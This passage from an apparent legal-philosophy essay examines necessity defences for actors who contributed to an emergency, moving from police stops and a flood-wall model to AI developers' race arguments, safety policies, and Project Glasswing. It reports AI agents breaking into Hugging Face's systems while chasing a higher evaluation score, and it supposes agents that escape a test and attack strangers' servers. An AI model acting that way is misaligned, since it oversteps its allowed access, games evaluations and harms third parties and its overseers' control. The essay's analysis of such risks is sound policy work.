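The objection that every history contains some mistake is harder to answer. Felix could have stood further away, or noted the licence plate and let Barnes go. According to the National Police Association, some of his critics blamed him for making the stop at all. The shooting would not have happened without the stop, but stopping a car over unpaid tolls is lawful and routine. If every earlier choice that contributed to the danger counted against officers, they would lose nearly every case, much as Argentina would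 under the most literal reading of Article 25.

*King* avoids this by counting only unlawful conduct. That works reasonably well for searches, because the Fourth Amendment already has detailed rules on what police may do at a door. It works less well for shootings, because an officer can create a deadly situation without breaking those rules, for example by stepping in front of a car. The Tenth Circuit's recklessness test covers that case and still excludes ordinary mistakes. Courts would have to decide what is reckless, but they already do that in many other areas of law.

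A recklessness test need not take away an officer's right to defend himself, which was Felix's main concern. A court could accept that an officer was entitled to shoot once his life was in danger, but still hold him liable for recklessly putting himself in danger. But under *Mendez* a separate claim requires a separate violation, and recklessly stepping onto a car probably isn't one. Unless state law provides another remedy, a judge who thinks Felix was reckless must either find the shooting unreasonable or leave Barnes's mother without a remedy.

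## Whether refusing the exception prevents emergencies

If courts had held Felix liable for stepping onto the car, other officers might not have stepped onto cars in later traffic stops. That alone could make a contribution bar worth having, even if it is harsh on the person in court. But the bar can prevent emergencies only if people think about the exception before they create an emergency and believe the law will refuse it.

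### The official and the flood wall

The figures in this example are invented. An official is responsible for a city's flood wall. Repairing it would lose him 1 unit of whatever he cares about and cut the chance of a flood next year from 25 per cent to 5 per cent. A flood would lose him 8 units, mostly through blame, but it would also bring him emergency powers worth 10, because he could postpone an election and give contracts to his friends.

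With no contribution bar, a flood leaves the official 2 better off. If he neglects the wall, he has a 25 per cent chance of that gain, or 0.5 on average. If he repairs it, he loses 1 and has only a 5 per cent chance of the gain, or −0.9 on average, so he does better to neglect it. If neglect forfeits the powers, it instead gives him a 25 per cent chance of losing 8, or −2 on average. Repair still averages −0.9, because he keeps the powers if a flood comes anyway, so he now does better to repair the wall.

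He may neglect the wall even if he doesn't want a flood, just as insurance makes people less careful without making them hope for a fire. If the powers were worth only 5 to him, every flood would leave him 3 worse off. But he would still neglect the wall, because he would be 0.75 worse off on average if he neglected it and 1.15 worse off if he repaired it. In this example he neglects the wall whenever the powers are worth more than 3.

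Unlike the official, Robinson's driver gains almost nothing from the exception, because permission to burn a field is of little use to someone not already facing a forest fire. If the exception were worth nothing to the official either, he would repair the wall even without a bar on claiming it, since neglect would leave him worse off by 2 and repair by 1.4. A driver who still ignores his muffler has probably not thought about forest fires at all, and a rule about firebreaks will not make him think about them.

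DeGirolami has similar doubts about Joe. The prospect of losing a defence to drunk driving is unlikely to stop a man who is drunk and swinging a broken bottle. DeGirolami thinks that a grand schemer might be deterred, since the scheme depends on the defence. He notes that deterrence gives no reason to treat reckless and deliberate creators differently, unless one group is easier to deter. He therefore justifies his own bar on the defence mainly by desert.

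### Penalties instead of a bar

The law could also let the official use the powers and punish him afterwards for the neglect, much as Robinson would punish the first act separately. Suppose he faces a penalty P whenever a flood follows neglect, and the courts enforce it with probability q. A flood after neglect is then worth 2 − qP to him, and repair is the better choice if qP is more than 5.6. If enforcement is 80 per cent likely, the penalty has to be more than 7.

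| Rule | Neglect | Repair | What he does |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bar | 0.5 | −0.9 | Neglects |
| Neglect forfeits the powers | −2 | −0.9 | Repairs |
| Someone else always gets the powers | −2 | −1.4 | Repairs |
| He keeps the powers, expected penalty 4 | −0.5 | −0.9 | Neglects |
| He keeps the powers, expected penalty 6 | −1 | −0.9 | Repairs |

A large enough penalty therefore deters the official as much as the bar does, and the people in the flooded streets still get help. Some officials will neglect the wall whatever the rule is. Suppose a flood kills 100 people if someone uses emergency powers and 300 if nobody does. With no bar, and every official neglecting his wall, each city averages 25 deaths a year. A bar lowers this to 5 where it deters the official but raises it to 75 where it doesn't, whereas a penalty that fails to deter leaves it at 25. Compared with having no bar, the bar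 saves lives overall only if it deters more than about 71 per cent of officials.

A state can also preserve its ability to respond to the emergency by giving the powers to somebody else, as the Romans did, provided that person is competent and can take over in time.

Deliberate creation is easier to deter than neglect, if the courts can prove it. An official who secretly opens the floodgates is certain to cause a flood, so he risks the penalty every time. An expected penalty of 2.9 is enough to make him prefer repair. The careless official needs 5.6, because three times out of four no flood comes and nobody punishes him. But officials who cause floods deliberately hide what they do, which lowers q.

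The law could instead punish neglect whether or not a flood follows. An expected penalty of just over 1.4 would then be enough to deter it. An inspector can also report a cracked wall in a dry year, when the official has no emergency powers to use against the inspector.

### When the official can block prosecution

Emergency powers may reduce the chance of punishment. An official who can dismiss prosecutors or postpone elections may reduce q to 5 per cent. The penalty would then have to exceed 112, which is probably more than any court can impose. If q is zero, no penalty is large enough. Yoon stood trial for the drone flights only after he lost office.

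A bar avoids this problem if a legislature or court applies it during the emergency, but an official who controls the prosecutors may also control the legislature or court. Whether a bar or a penalty works better depends on which of these institutions he influences least.

The law can also grant the powers that save lives while withholding those that protect the official. He could order an evacuation and requisition boats, but not postpone the election or dismiss a prosecutor. This would make later punishment more likely and a flood less attractive to him. If the remaining powers were worth only 2 to him, he would repair the wall even without a penalty.

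### Keeping a refusal once lives are at stake

A legislature can announce in January that it will deny emergency powers to any official who has neglected his city's flood wall. If the city floods in June, refusing those powers will come too late to prompt repairs and may cost lives, so the legislature will be under great pressure to grant them. The announcement will not deter an official who expects the legislature to give in.

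In the example, the official repairs the wall only if he thinks the legislature is more than 56 per cent likely to keep its word and refuse him emergency powers. That is hardest to believe when the powers would save the most people, so the bar deters least when the danger is greatest. DeGirolami's presumption has the same weakness, because it can be overridden when the stakes are high enough. Penalties are easier to carry out, because prosecuting an official a year later does not leave anyone stranded. But by then the public may have forgiven an official who seemed to rescue them.

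Even if a legislature could keep such a promise, it is not obvious that it should. Finkelstein and Katz (2008), in *Contrived Defenses and Deterrent Threats*, discuss a homeowner who tells a thief to drop the television or be shot. The law generally forbids killing just to protect property. Many people think the homeowner may still make the threat, because it will probably work and nobody will be hurt. But if the thief keeps the television, the threat has failed, and he does not deserve to die for stealing.

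Finkelstein and Katz find it surprisingly hard to justify allowing the threat but forbidding the shot. If the owner may make a sincere threat, perhaps he may also set up a spring gun, which fires automatically, and warn thieves about it. Larry Alexander has defended such devices by arguing that an owner may also keep his property on a dangerous mountain top, even if he knows that a thief will die trying to reach it. And if the owner may leave the shooting to a machine, it is unclear why he may not resolve to shoot as reliably as the machine would. Finkelstein and Katz are inclined to accept this and to judge the threat and the shot together, as parts of one plan. The plan must still be proportionate, so nobody may threaten extreme force to prevent a minor trespass.

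They judge contrived defences in the same way. A man who provokes an attack so that he can kill in self-defence does something that would be lawful on its own but is part of a wicked plan. They favour the German scholar Joachim Hruschka's theory that people have a secondary duty not to put themselves in a position where they may have to break the law. Nobody is punished for breaching that duty alone, but a person who breaches it and then does harm cannot use the defence he created. The theory needs limits that Hruschka has not supplied. A man who buys a painting he hates and burns it has also arranged to do lawfully what would otherwise be a crime, but nobody thinks he should be convicted.

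Finkelstein and Katz argue that judging each act separately reverses the answer in both kinds of case. The schemer would keep his defence, and the homeowner could not even make a sincere threat. Anyone who wants to deny the schemer his defence therefore has some reason to let people carry out deterrent threats.

This seems to support a legislature that refuses powers to a negligent official, but the requirement of proportionality counts heavily against such a refusal. The thief heard the warning and could have put down the television. The people in the flooded streets did not neglect the wall, and many of them had no way to make the official repair it. A plan that exposes them to drowning to influence him is much harder to defend than one that endangers only the person it warns. Finkelstein and Katz themselves have doubts about harsh refusals, and suggest that a man who starves himself so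 that he can steal a loaf of bread should perhaps keep his defence.

Christopher (2011), in *Permissible Parts in Impermissible Wholes & Impermissible Parts in Permissible Wholes*, objects that one act can be both a contrived defence and the execution of a deterrent threat. Suppose an owner warns a thief that he will kill him. The owner knows the warning will probably deter the thief but hopes it will provoke an attack. The thief takes the property and attacks, and the owner kills him. The killing seems permissible as part of a plan to deter theft but impermissible as part of a plan to contrive self-defence. One could reply that an owner who hopes for an attack does not have an acceptable plan, but then Finkelstein and Katz would need to explain which aim counts when a plan has two. Christopher accepts that such cases are unusual and that the link between the two problems may hold in most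 others.

Mixed aims are more common in politics. An opposition party might threaten to refuse powers partly to get the wall repaired and partly because it would be glad to see the official fail.

A constitution can make a refusal more believable by putting the decision beyond an ordinary vote. *Contracting for Catastrophe* (Voigt, 2021) suggests that emergency provisions can similarly protect politicians and citizens from the urge to do something, however unwise, straight after a disaster. But a rule that nobody can relax is like the spring gun, and in the flood example it would harm the wrong people.

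### What the cross-country studies found

Economists have tested some of these ideas by comparing constitutions. According to Voigt, the share of countries with emergency provisions in their constitutions rose from about 70 per cent at the end of the Second World War to about 90 per cent by 2000. *Why Do Governments Call a State of Emergency?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2024) counted at least 137 countries that had a state of emergency at some point between 1985 and 2014. Where constitutions made it easier to declare one, governments did so more often after natural disasters, but not more often in response to political turmoil.

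Bjørnskov and Voigt's *Emergencies* (2022) is the study most relevant to the flood wall. It covers up to 1,511 observations from 122 countries between 1990 and 2011, each for one country in a year when it had a natural disaster. The researchers scored each constitution from 0 to 1 on how easily the government could declare an emergency, and again on the powers it would gain, including dissolving parliament, suspending rights, seizing property and censoring the press. They then used regression to compare deaths, controlling for the number of people the disasters affected, population, income, type of government, region and other factors.

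Countries whose constitutions gave governments stronger powers had more deaths. A country one standard deviation higher on the powers scale had about 16 per cent more deaths (95 per cent confidence interval roughly 4 to 29 per cent; coefficient 0.807, standard error 0.296). The power to suspend rights accounted for most of the association. The ease of declaring an emergency had no clear overall effect.

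Bjørnskov and Voigt treat the result as causal and suspect that governments use disasters for other purposes, such as increasing regulation and spending. Their main argument is that disasters strike more or less at random, but this is not true of the constitutions countries adopt. A state that gives its president sweeping powers may also have worse hospitals or a weaker civil service, and the controls capture such differences only partly. The association was also no stronger when a government had declared an emergency, which is awkward for their explanation. They reply that governments may act as if an emergency existed without declaring one, and that their estimates for declarations are imprecise.

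Their other studies mostly concern abuse after an emergency has begun. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, 2022) examined 853 declarations and classified 115, or about 13 per cent, as unlawful. Autocracies broke their constitutions more often than democracies did. Emergencies were also more likely to be unconstitutional where a second chamber of parliament had to approve them, perhaps because some governments ignored the extra requirement. If so, denying emergency powers to governments that contributed to the emergency might also make more emergencies unlawful without reducing their number.

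Bjørnskov and Voigt (2026), in *Covid and the Constitution*, found that unlawful emergencies during the pandemic were more likely among democracies, and that more permissive emergency provisions raised the risk. In the other study, by contrast, violations were more common under strict approval rules.

*When Does Terror Induce a State of Emergency?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt 2020), a study of 79 countries, found that governments were less likely to declare emergencies in election years. Bjørnskov and Voigt think this is because governments expect emergencies to be unpopular. If they are right, voters already impose something like the penalty in the flood-wall example, at least while the government could lose an election. Countries already under a state of emergency were also more likely to suffer further terrorist attacks. This could mean emergency rule provokes attacks, but governments also tend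 to keep emergencies in force where they expect more attacks.

### Why this does not show that governments create emergencies

In their disaster study, Bjørnskov and Voigt chose earthquakes, storms and floods because governments do not cause them, so the response could be studied separately from the cause. The extra deaths therefore cannot be evidence that anyone staged a riot or provoked a neighbouring country.

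These figures could still reflect neglect. An official who expects strong powers may leave the flood wall unrepaired, as in the example, and more people will die when the river rises. But censorship during the flood, a slow rescue or a weak state could produce the same figures. In one of the study's checks, the strength of emergency powers had almost no correlation with the share of the population affected by disasters. This is slight evidence against neglect, because widespread neglect of flood walls should leave more people flooded. The check is crude, though, because some precautions, such as warning sirens, reduce deaths without reducing the number of people affected.

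To test whether emergency powers encourage neglect, researchers would need to measure prevention before each disaster, using maintenance budgets, inspection reports and the warnings that officials received. They could then compare countries before and after a change in their emergency powers with similar countries that made no change. If weaker powers make officials more careful, then preventable emergencies such as riots and dam failures should become less common after a country weakens its powers, while earthquakes should continue at the same rate.

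Testing for manufactured emergencies would be harder. Several researchers could independently classify the causes of the 853 declarations from court findings and official archives, without knowing what powers each government stood to gain. They would miss schemes that nobody uncovered, which are probably most common where the government controls the courts and the archives. Even with a good study, they would learn little about the contribution bar itself unless enough countries had adopted one to allow a comparison. American states have different bars on the necessity defence, but comparing them may not help much because few drivers are likely to know which rule applies where they live.

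## AI developers who respond to risks they helped create

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, have spent years working out when an exception should apply to them. Several of their leaders say that AI could cause a catastrophe, and some give that danger as a reason to build it themselves. Few laws forbid what these companies do, so they rarely need to plead necessity in court. Instead, they want to be released from their own safety promises, or from the ordinary duty not to expose strangers to grave risks.

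### The case for careful firms at the front

In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how it wants its Claude models to behave, Anthropic says AI might be one of the most dangerous technologies in human history and calls its decision to develop it anyway "a calculated bet". Anthropic argues that if powerful AI is "coming regardless", it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others. It adds that selling Claude pays for research on frontier models and gives the company more influence over policy and industry norms.

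The argument has force because safety researchers need access to the most capable models to find out how they fail. A government drafting rules will also probably listen more to a company that builds such models than to one that refused to. If a careless rival would otherwise have built the same model three months later, the public may be better off because a careful firm built it first.

But this argument depends heavily on the claim that human-level AI is coming regardless. *What if we just didn't build AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that some people treat its arrival as an axiom. Even if human-level AI would have arrived without a particular firm, that firm may still have made it arrive sooner.

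Elon Musk has used the first half of the argument, that AI will be developed anyway, without the second, that taking part makes it safer. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes him as saying in 2025 that he had been dragging his feet on AI until he realised "it's happening whether I do it or not" and decided he would rather be a participant than a spectator. A looter could use the same reasoning to justify stealing from a shop that a crowd is already emptying. Anthropic's argument is better because the company also claims that its presence reduces the danger, and that claim could turn out to be false.

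### Whether anyone has to race

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the developers' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by continuing, no matter what the other does, although both would be better off if both stopped.

Katja Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, doubts that developers are in any such position. She imagines chess champions playing hard at an event where all the prizes are for checkers, and says their efforts don't make it a chess tournament. Similarly, companies may be racing even though going fast isn't the best choice for them, even selfishly. She also pictures cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies can, though nobody knows whether the horses hold treasure or enemy agents. The difference between racing and having good reason to race matters,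 she argues, when people use the race to justify imposing heavy burdens on others or to give up on persuading rivals to slow down.

Grace's argument works best against developers who are after the benefits of advanced AI. Anthropic could reply that it is worried about other developers' AI, since a hostile system that escaped from one of them would soon threaten everyone. That reply is fair, but it justifies building another system only if doing so makes the others' systems less dangerous.

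*The AI Race Isn't Real*, by the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), criticises the idea that the United States and China are in an AI race. It argues that AI competition has no finish line, and that leads don't last because knowledge leaks. OpenAI disclosed little about the methods behind o1, its first "reasoning" model, but its release in September 2024 showed competitors that the approach worked. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1. Rivals can also train a model on another model's answers. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of doing this, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges.

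DeepSeek may have started work before o1 appeared, so nobody can tell from the dates how much time OpenAI saved it. Still, the episode is hard to reconcile with the idea that a developer affects its rivals only by staying ahead of them. Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that some leads have lasted for decades, as in stealth aircraft and the machines that print advanced chips, but attribute them to factories and practical know-how that are much harder to copy than software.

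They also consider whether an AI system that improves itself might turn a small lead into a permanent one. They doubt it, because returns usually diminish and every developer needs chips and electricity. The possibility looks less remote since OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern". However, self-improvement would also make it more dangerous to be first with a system nobody can control. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that month that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. He believes Anthropic is trying its best but admits it has no plan yet for making a superintelligence safe. His colleague Jacob Coxon, who was leaving the company, said neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly.

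If knowledge leaks as easily as Arbel and Tokson think, the leading company has the strongest reason to stop, because stopping would also leave its imitators without new work to copy. A company in fifth place would change very little by stopping.

### Why staying can be right when entering was wrong

In an invented example, the chance of an AI catastrophe is 20 per cent if a certain firm never enters the industry, 26 per cent if it enters and then quits, and 23 per cent if it enters and stays. Entry might raise the risk by attracting investors, training researchers whom rivals later hire, and revealing which methods work. Those effects remain if the firm quits, but its safety research stops.

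Once the firm has entered, staying is the better choice, because the risk is 23 per cent if it stays and 26 per cent if it leaves. Its managers can honestly say that the world would be more dangerous without them, but if the firm had never existed, the risk would have been 20 per cent. Robinson could approve of the decision to stay and still hold the firm responsible for the decision to enter.

How much blame a developer deserves for entering the field depends on what it expected. Suppose its managers thought that entering would reduce the risk to 17 per cent if their example made rivals more careful, and raise it to 23 per cent if it didn't. If they gave the good outcome a 60 per cent chance, they expected an average risk of 19.4 per cent, so entering looked slightly better than staying out. If they gave it only a 40 per cent chance, they expected an average risk of 20.6 per cent and knowingly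 made matters worse.

The managers may also be ignoring other options. If the firm could reduce the risk to 21 per cent by staying in business but training its models more slowly, a plea of necessity for continuing at full speed would fail for the ordinary reason that a less harmful alternative existed, no matter who caused the danger.

The firm faces the same comparison before every new model. If each model adds one percentage point to the risk whether the firm then stays or quits, staying will always be 3 points safer than quitting, but the risk will rise from 23 to 33 per cent over ten models.

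With a second firm in the same position, the risk is 26 per cent if only one firm stops, 23 per cent if both carry on and 10 per cent if both stop. A firm that cares only about the risk should carry on if it is sure the other will, but stop if it is sure the other will stop. This is an assurance game, which is much easier to escape than a prisoner's dilemma. If r is the chance that the other firm stops, the average risk is 10r + 26(1 − r) for a firm that stops and 26r + 23(1 − r) for one that carries on. Stopping is better if r is more than 3/19, or about 16 per cent.

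The firms would face a prisoner's dilemma only if they also cared enough about something besides safety, such as profit or being first. Developers who say that they are trapped and that safety matters most to them should therefore be eager for any agreement that lets each firm check that the others have stopped.

Nobody can observe how often AI causes a catastrophe, but researchers could measure some of the steps that lead to one. Rivals' dated research plans would show whether their timelines shifted after a release such as o1, and by how many months. Hiring and investment records would show whether an entrant brought new people and money into the field or took them from other AI companies. To estimate the benefits of entry, researchers could look for safeguards that rivals copied. OpenAI published its first safety framework in December 2023, three months after Anthropic did, but the timing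 alone doesn't prove that Anthropic's framework led to OpenAI's. Several groups of forecasters could then estimate all three risks from the same evidence. The estimate for a world in which the firm never entered the field would be the least certain, and most of the relevant documents belong to companies with an interest in the answer.

### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Some developers' safety rules already take rivals into account. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to reducing the risks of its own models to acceptable levels, whatever other developers did, until version 3.0 ended that commitment in February 2026. The version that took effect on 8 July 2026, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it cannot commit to following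 alone. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It adds that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for.

The policy still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead in building a model able to automate AI research, it will hold back until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures, it will match or exceed those measures, delaying if necessary. This second commitment is the right strategy in the assurance game. But when several companies are close together and at least one is careless, Anthropic promises no delay, although it says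 it would "strongly consider" one. Anthropic made clear in its notes on version 3.1 that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate.

Anthropic has also limited how it may use the argument about rivals. Suppose it concludes that AI is creating a high level of risk across the industry, but goes ahead partly because its own models add little to "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". It must then publish an analysis of its competitors, explain how the comparison affected its decision, set out any benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the report must be approved by Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees choose part of the board and have no financial stake in the company.

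The word "unavoidably" is the weak point. If Anthropic's releases helped its rivals catch up, some of the risk those rivals pose was avoidable, and Anthropic was among those who could have avoided it. None of the four required items covers this. The firm in the example could report that staying removes 3 points of risk without mentioning that its entry added 6. Anthropic could fix this by adding an estimate of how much its own work has sped up its competitors.

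There are still good arguments for the change, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, gives one. Under the old policy, Anthropic had a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a danger threshold, because admitting it could have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause. Governments have a similar reason not to inspect their flood walls if knowing about a crack would prevent them from claiming necessity.

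*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, written by someone who pushed for the change, points out that earlier versions of the policy had warned that Anthropic might revise key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. A commenter on the LessWrong copy replies that the company could have made the promise conditional from the start, and calls the move from an unconditional policy to a conditional one "massive". The commenter has the stronger argument, because people who relied on the old promise, perhaps by joining the company or defending it against critics, helped it reach the position from which it now says it cannot keep that promise alone.

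OpenAI's clause is narrower. The April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* lets the company lower its safeguards against a particular danger if it can "rigorously confirm" that another frontier developer has built or released a system with that dangerous capability and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must also judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause soon after it appeared. OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach in May 2026, but by August it was rewriting the document.

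Since OpenAI must keep its safeguards stronger than those of the rival it cites, two companies with the same clause could not keep undercutting each other. But developers could still all lower their safeguards to just above those of the least careful one. Each might also judge correctly that its own reduction was too small to matter, even if five such reductions together mattered a good deal.

OpenAI's conditions don't cover its own contribution to the risk either. If R1 had been dangerous enough to trigger the clause, OpenAI could have invoked it because of a rival's model that o1 had helped to inspire. Nobody suggests that OpenAI released o1 in order to use the clause, so it would be closer to the careless driver than to the grand schemer. But a court decides whether to accept the driver's plea, while OpenAI's own leadership decides whether to use the clause. Anthropic writes that it would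 be best for third parties to decide which developers' safety arguments are adequate.

### The training pauses of 2026

A firm that says it has no alternative but to continue is making a claim about what would happen if it stopped. OpenAI stopped some of its work in the summer of 2026, which is a small test of that claim.

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the breach had forced the company to pause training. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was about to finish, had reached the most dangerous level in its framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI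 said on 18 August that it had paused two weeks of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on models meant for release. The company was also keeping its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, and many projects involving Astra or cybersecurity had to wait until they met a stricter security standard. OpenAI released Astra in early September to great acclaim.

OpenAI therefore paused alone, apparently without a legal requirement, and remained a competitor. This disproves the simplest version of the claim, that any pause leaves somebody worse in control of the future. It is much weaker evidence about a long pause, because this one lasted only two weeks and much of the company's other work continued. OpenAI also had its own reasons to stop, since a second break-in would have hurt its business.

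In law, the question is whether the particular act could have waited, and developers could apply the same test. A company might well be able to wait two weeks or three months for better security, but not two years. If it wants an exception, it should say how long a delay it could accept and what it thinks would go wrong after that. Each pause then adds some evidence, because outsiders can check whether customers left and whether rivals slowed down, sped up or didn't react.

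Many people at these companies say their companies cannot slow down much on their own. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer". About 1,337 employees of the main Western AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development, in a statement quoted by Import AI, a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a pause "because the Chinese won't pause".

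If each company is waiting for the others, it makes sense to ask a government to restrain them all. Yet Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accused OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits. A company can have good reasons to oppose a bad bill. But if it regularly opposes rules that would also bind its rivals, it helps keep them unrestrained, and its complaint about them begins to resemble the argument of Cohen's kidnapper.

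Governments may be too slow to help with the risks of AI. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei compares political institutions facing AI to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. But Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the companies setting the pace of AI development, and slower development would give governments more time to respond.

### Project Glasswing

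In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that it considered too dangerous for general release. The model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system designed for security. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave a group of technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, access to the model so that they could repair their own systems and important open-source software before attackers had similar tools. It offered them $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security work.

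Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* describes the case as Anthropic's founding idea in practice, since a safety-focused developer reached a dangerous capability first and used it for defence. The writer, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, is also uneasy about the premise that the only protection against dangerous models is to build them first. The model's abilities came from general improvements that every other developer was pursuing. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, expected that within about six months freely available models would be as good at finding flaws.

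If Stamos was right, there were two dangers. Anthropic created the first by building Mythos, which someone might steal or misuse, and reduced it by restricting access. The second was that attackers would soon get comparable tools elsewhere. Anthropic may have hastened this by showing what was possible, but probably did not cause it. Mythos could help against the second danger, and withholding it from everyone would have left old flaws for somebody else to find.

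Anthropic therefore had strong reasons to help, and the duty to rescue adds another to the extent that Anthropic had itself increased the danger. But a duty to help doesn't include a right to decide who gets helped. A man who sets fire to a street ought to help put it out, but if there isn't enough water for every house, his neighbours may still object to his deciding which to save. Bruce Schneier and David Lie complain in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, published on Schneier on Security, that a private company was deciding alone which parts of the world's infrastructure to defend first. They note that if it overlooked a flaw in a hospital's software, people who had no say in the decision would suffer the consequences.

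They think it was sensible to begin with the makers of the most widely used software, where Mythos was also likely to perform best. They worry more about medical devices, industrial controls and regional banks, where an attacker who knew the field might get more out of the model than Anthropic's engineers could. They propose giving specialists in those fields access and publishing much more about the model's performance, including how often it raised false alarms. The published data would also help outsiders judge how unusual Mythos was, since the security company Aisle said it had reproduced many of the published examples with smaller, cheaper public models. But giving more people access would also increase the risk that someone leaks or misuses the model.

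Anthropic's choice of participants was justified for the first few weeks, because somebody had to draw up the first list quickly and Anthropic knew the model best. After that, it could have asked an independent panel to set priorities and hear requests from those left out, while keeping control of its own security. Two of the participants, Amazon and Google, are investors in Anthropic. The panel might well have chosen them too, but hospitals further down the list would have had more reason to accept the result.

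Anthropic told Platformer that it had briefed senior US officials before the launch and offered to help the government evaluate the model, though it was unclear whether the government would accept. At the time, the two were in court over the government's attempt to label the company a supply-chain risk. Such a dispute makes it harder for a developer to hand a decision to the government, the obvious outside body to make it.

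### Agents on strangers' servers

The software companies in Glasswing had agreed to take part. The question is harder when a developer wants to protect people without asking them. Suppose a company's AI agents escape from a test, break into 300 servers owned by strangers, and use them to attack other computers. The company knows how to stop the agents, but it would have to enter the servers through the same security hole. Most countries make it a crime to enter someone's computer without permission.

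Before breaking into the servers, the company should check whether the agents still depend on a model running on its own machines. If they do, it can switch the model off. It needs to enter the servers only if the agents have copied a model or left other programs running. Even then, it can call the owners and their hosting companies. If 260 owners give permission or fix the problem themselves within a day, the company might need to claim necessity only for the other 40 servers.

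Under a strict contribution bar like Colorado's, the company has no defence for those 40, even if nobody could have foreseen the escape. New York's rule would bar the defence only if the company had been at fault, for instance by skipping a containment test. DeGirolami's presumption requires an earlier crime committed at least recklessly, and launching badly contained agents may not be a crime. The presumption seems fair to drivers but could let a reckless company keep its defence. If legislators want it to apply to such companies, they first need to make reckless release an offence.

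Robinson would let the company enter if this prevents more harm than it causes, and then look at what its managers expected when they launched the agents. If they knew of a serious risk that the agents would escape and that the company would have to break in after them, they would be reckless about the break-in. But computer-trespass offences usually require intent or knowledge, so Robinson's rule might leave them guilty of no offence. Compensation would then have to be the main remedy. The company should pay for the damage its agents did and any it caused by going in after them, much as the shipowner in *Vincent* had to pay for damage to the dock.

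The argument from public danger is very strong if the agents are about to erase a hospital's records, especially if only the company understands how they work. It is weak if the agents are idle on a server whose owner will be back on Monday. The company may also misjudge the harm its own entry would do, since it has never seen these systems and a command that stops an agent could crash a machine that patients depend on. Under Gross's model, whoever breaks in should also say so at once and accept the public's judgment.

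The developer could ask a court to decide, as the FBI has done. In April 2021 the US Justice Department announced that the FBI, with a court's permission, had removed hackers' malicious code from hundreds of privately owned computers without first asking the owners. The developer needs such a check more than the FBI did, because it has a motive to delete the records of what its agents had done, and could do so while removing them. A court could let the developer send the command to stop the agents, but only after an independent investigator had copied the evidence. The main difficulty is that the 40 servers may be in a dozen countries, and a judge in one country cannot usually authorise breaking into a server in another.

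When an attack is too urgent to wait for a judge, the best rule would probably let the company stop the agents' programs but change nothing else, and require it to record every step and tell the owners and the authorities within hours. Removing the agents' files and investigating the break-in can wait for permission. The company remains liable throughout. A court should ask why breaking in was the company's only way to stop the agents, since the company may have caused that itself by launching agents it could not switch off remotely.

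### Programmers who decide in advance

The company might prepare for such an escape by writing a program that automatically follows its agents into any server they enter. It could not then claim to have acted in the heat of the moment, because it would have chosen its response months earlier.

The philosopher Filippo Santoni de Sio considers a similar problem in *Killing by Autonomous Vehicles and the Legal Doctrine of Necessity* (2017). He asks whether the law of necessity could guide people who program self-driving cars for unavoidable crashes, where the car can only hit one person or another. Like criminal lawyers, he separates justification from excuse. A court may sympathise with a frightened driver who swerves into a pedestrian to save himself, but a programmer who writes an instruction to swerve is under no such pressure, so he needs a justification.

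English and American law has been very reluctant to allow intentional killing outside self-defence, even to save more lives. In *Dudley and Stephens* (1884), English judges convicted two shipwrecked sailors of murder for killing and eating a cabin boy, although they might otherwise have starved. Santoni de Sio therefore doubts that programmers can simply set a car to minimise deaths. He thinks people's rights and responsibilities matter as well as the number at risk.

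Programming also turns a driver's single choice to swerve into a general rule, which a manufacturer may install in a million cars. Barak drew the same distinction between an interrogator's improvisation and the directives of the interrogator's agency. The manufacturer is acting more like a legislator than like someone in an emergency, which is a good reason for public authorities to approve the instruction before it is installed.

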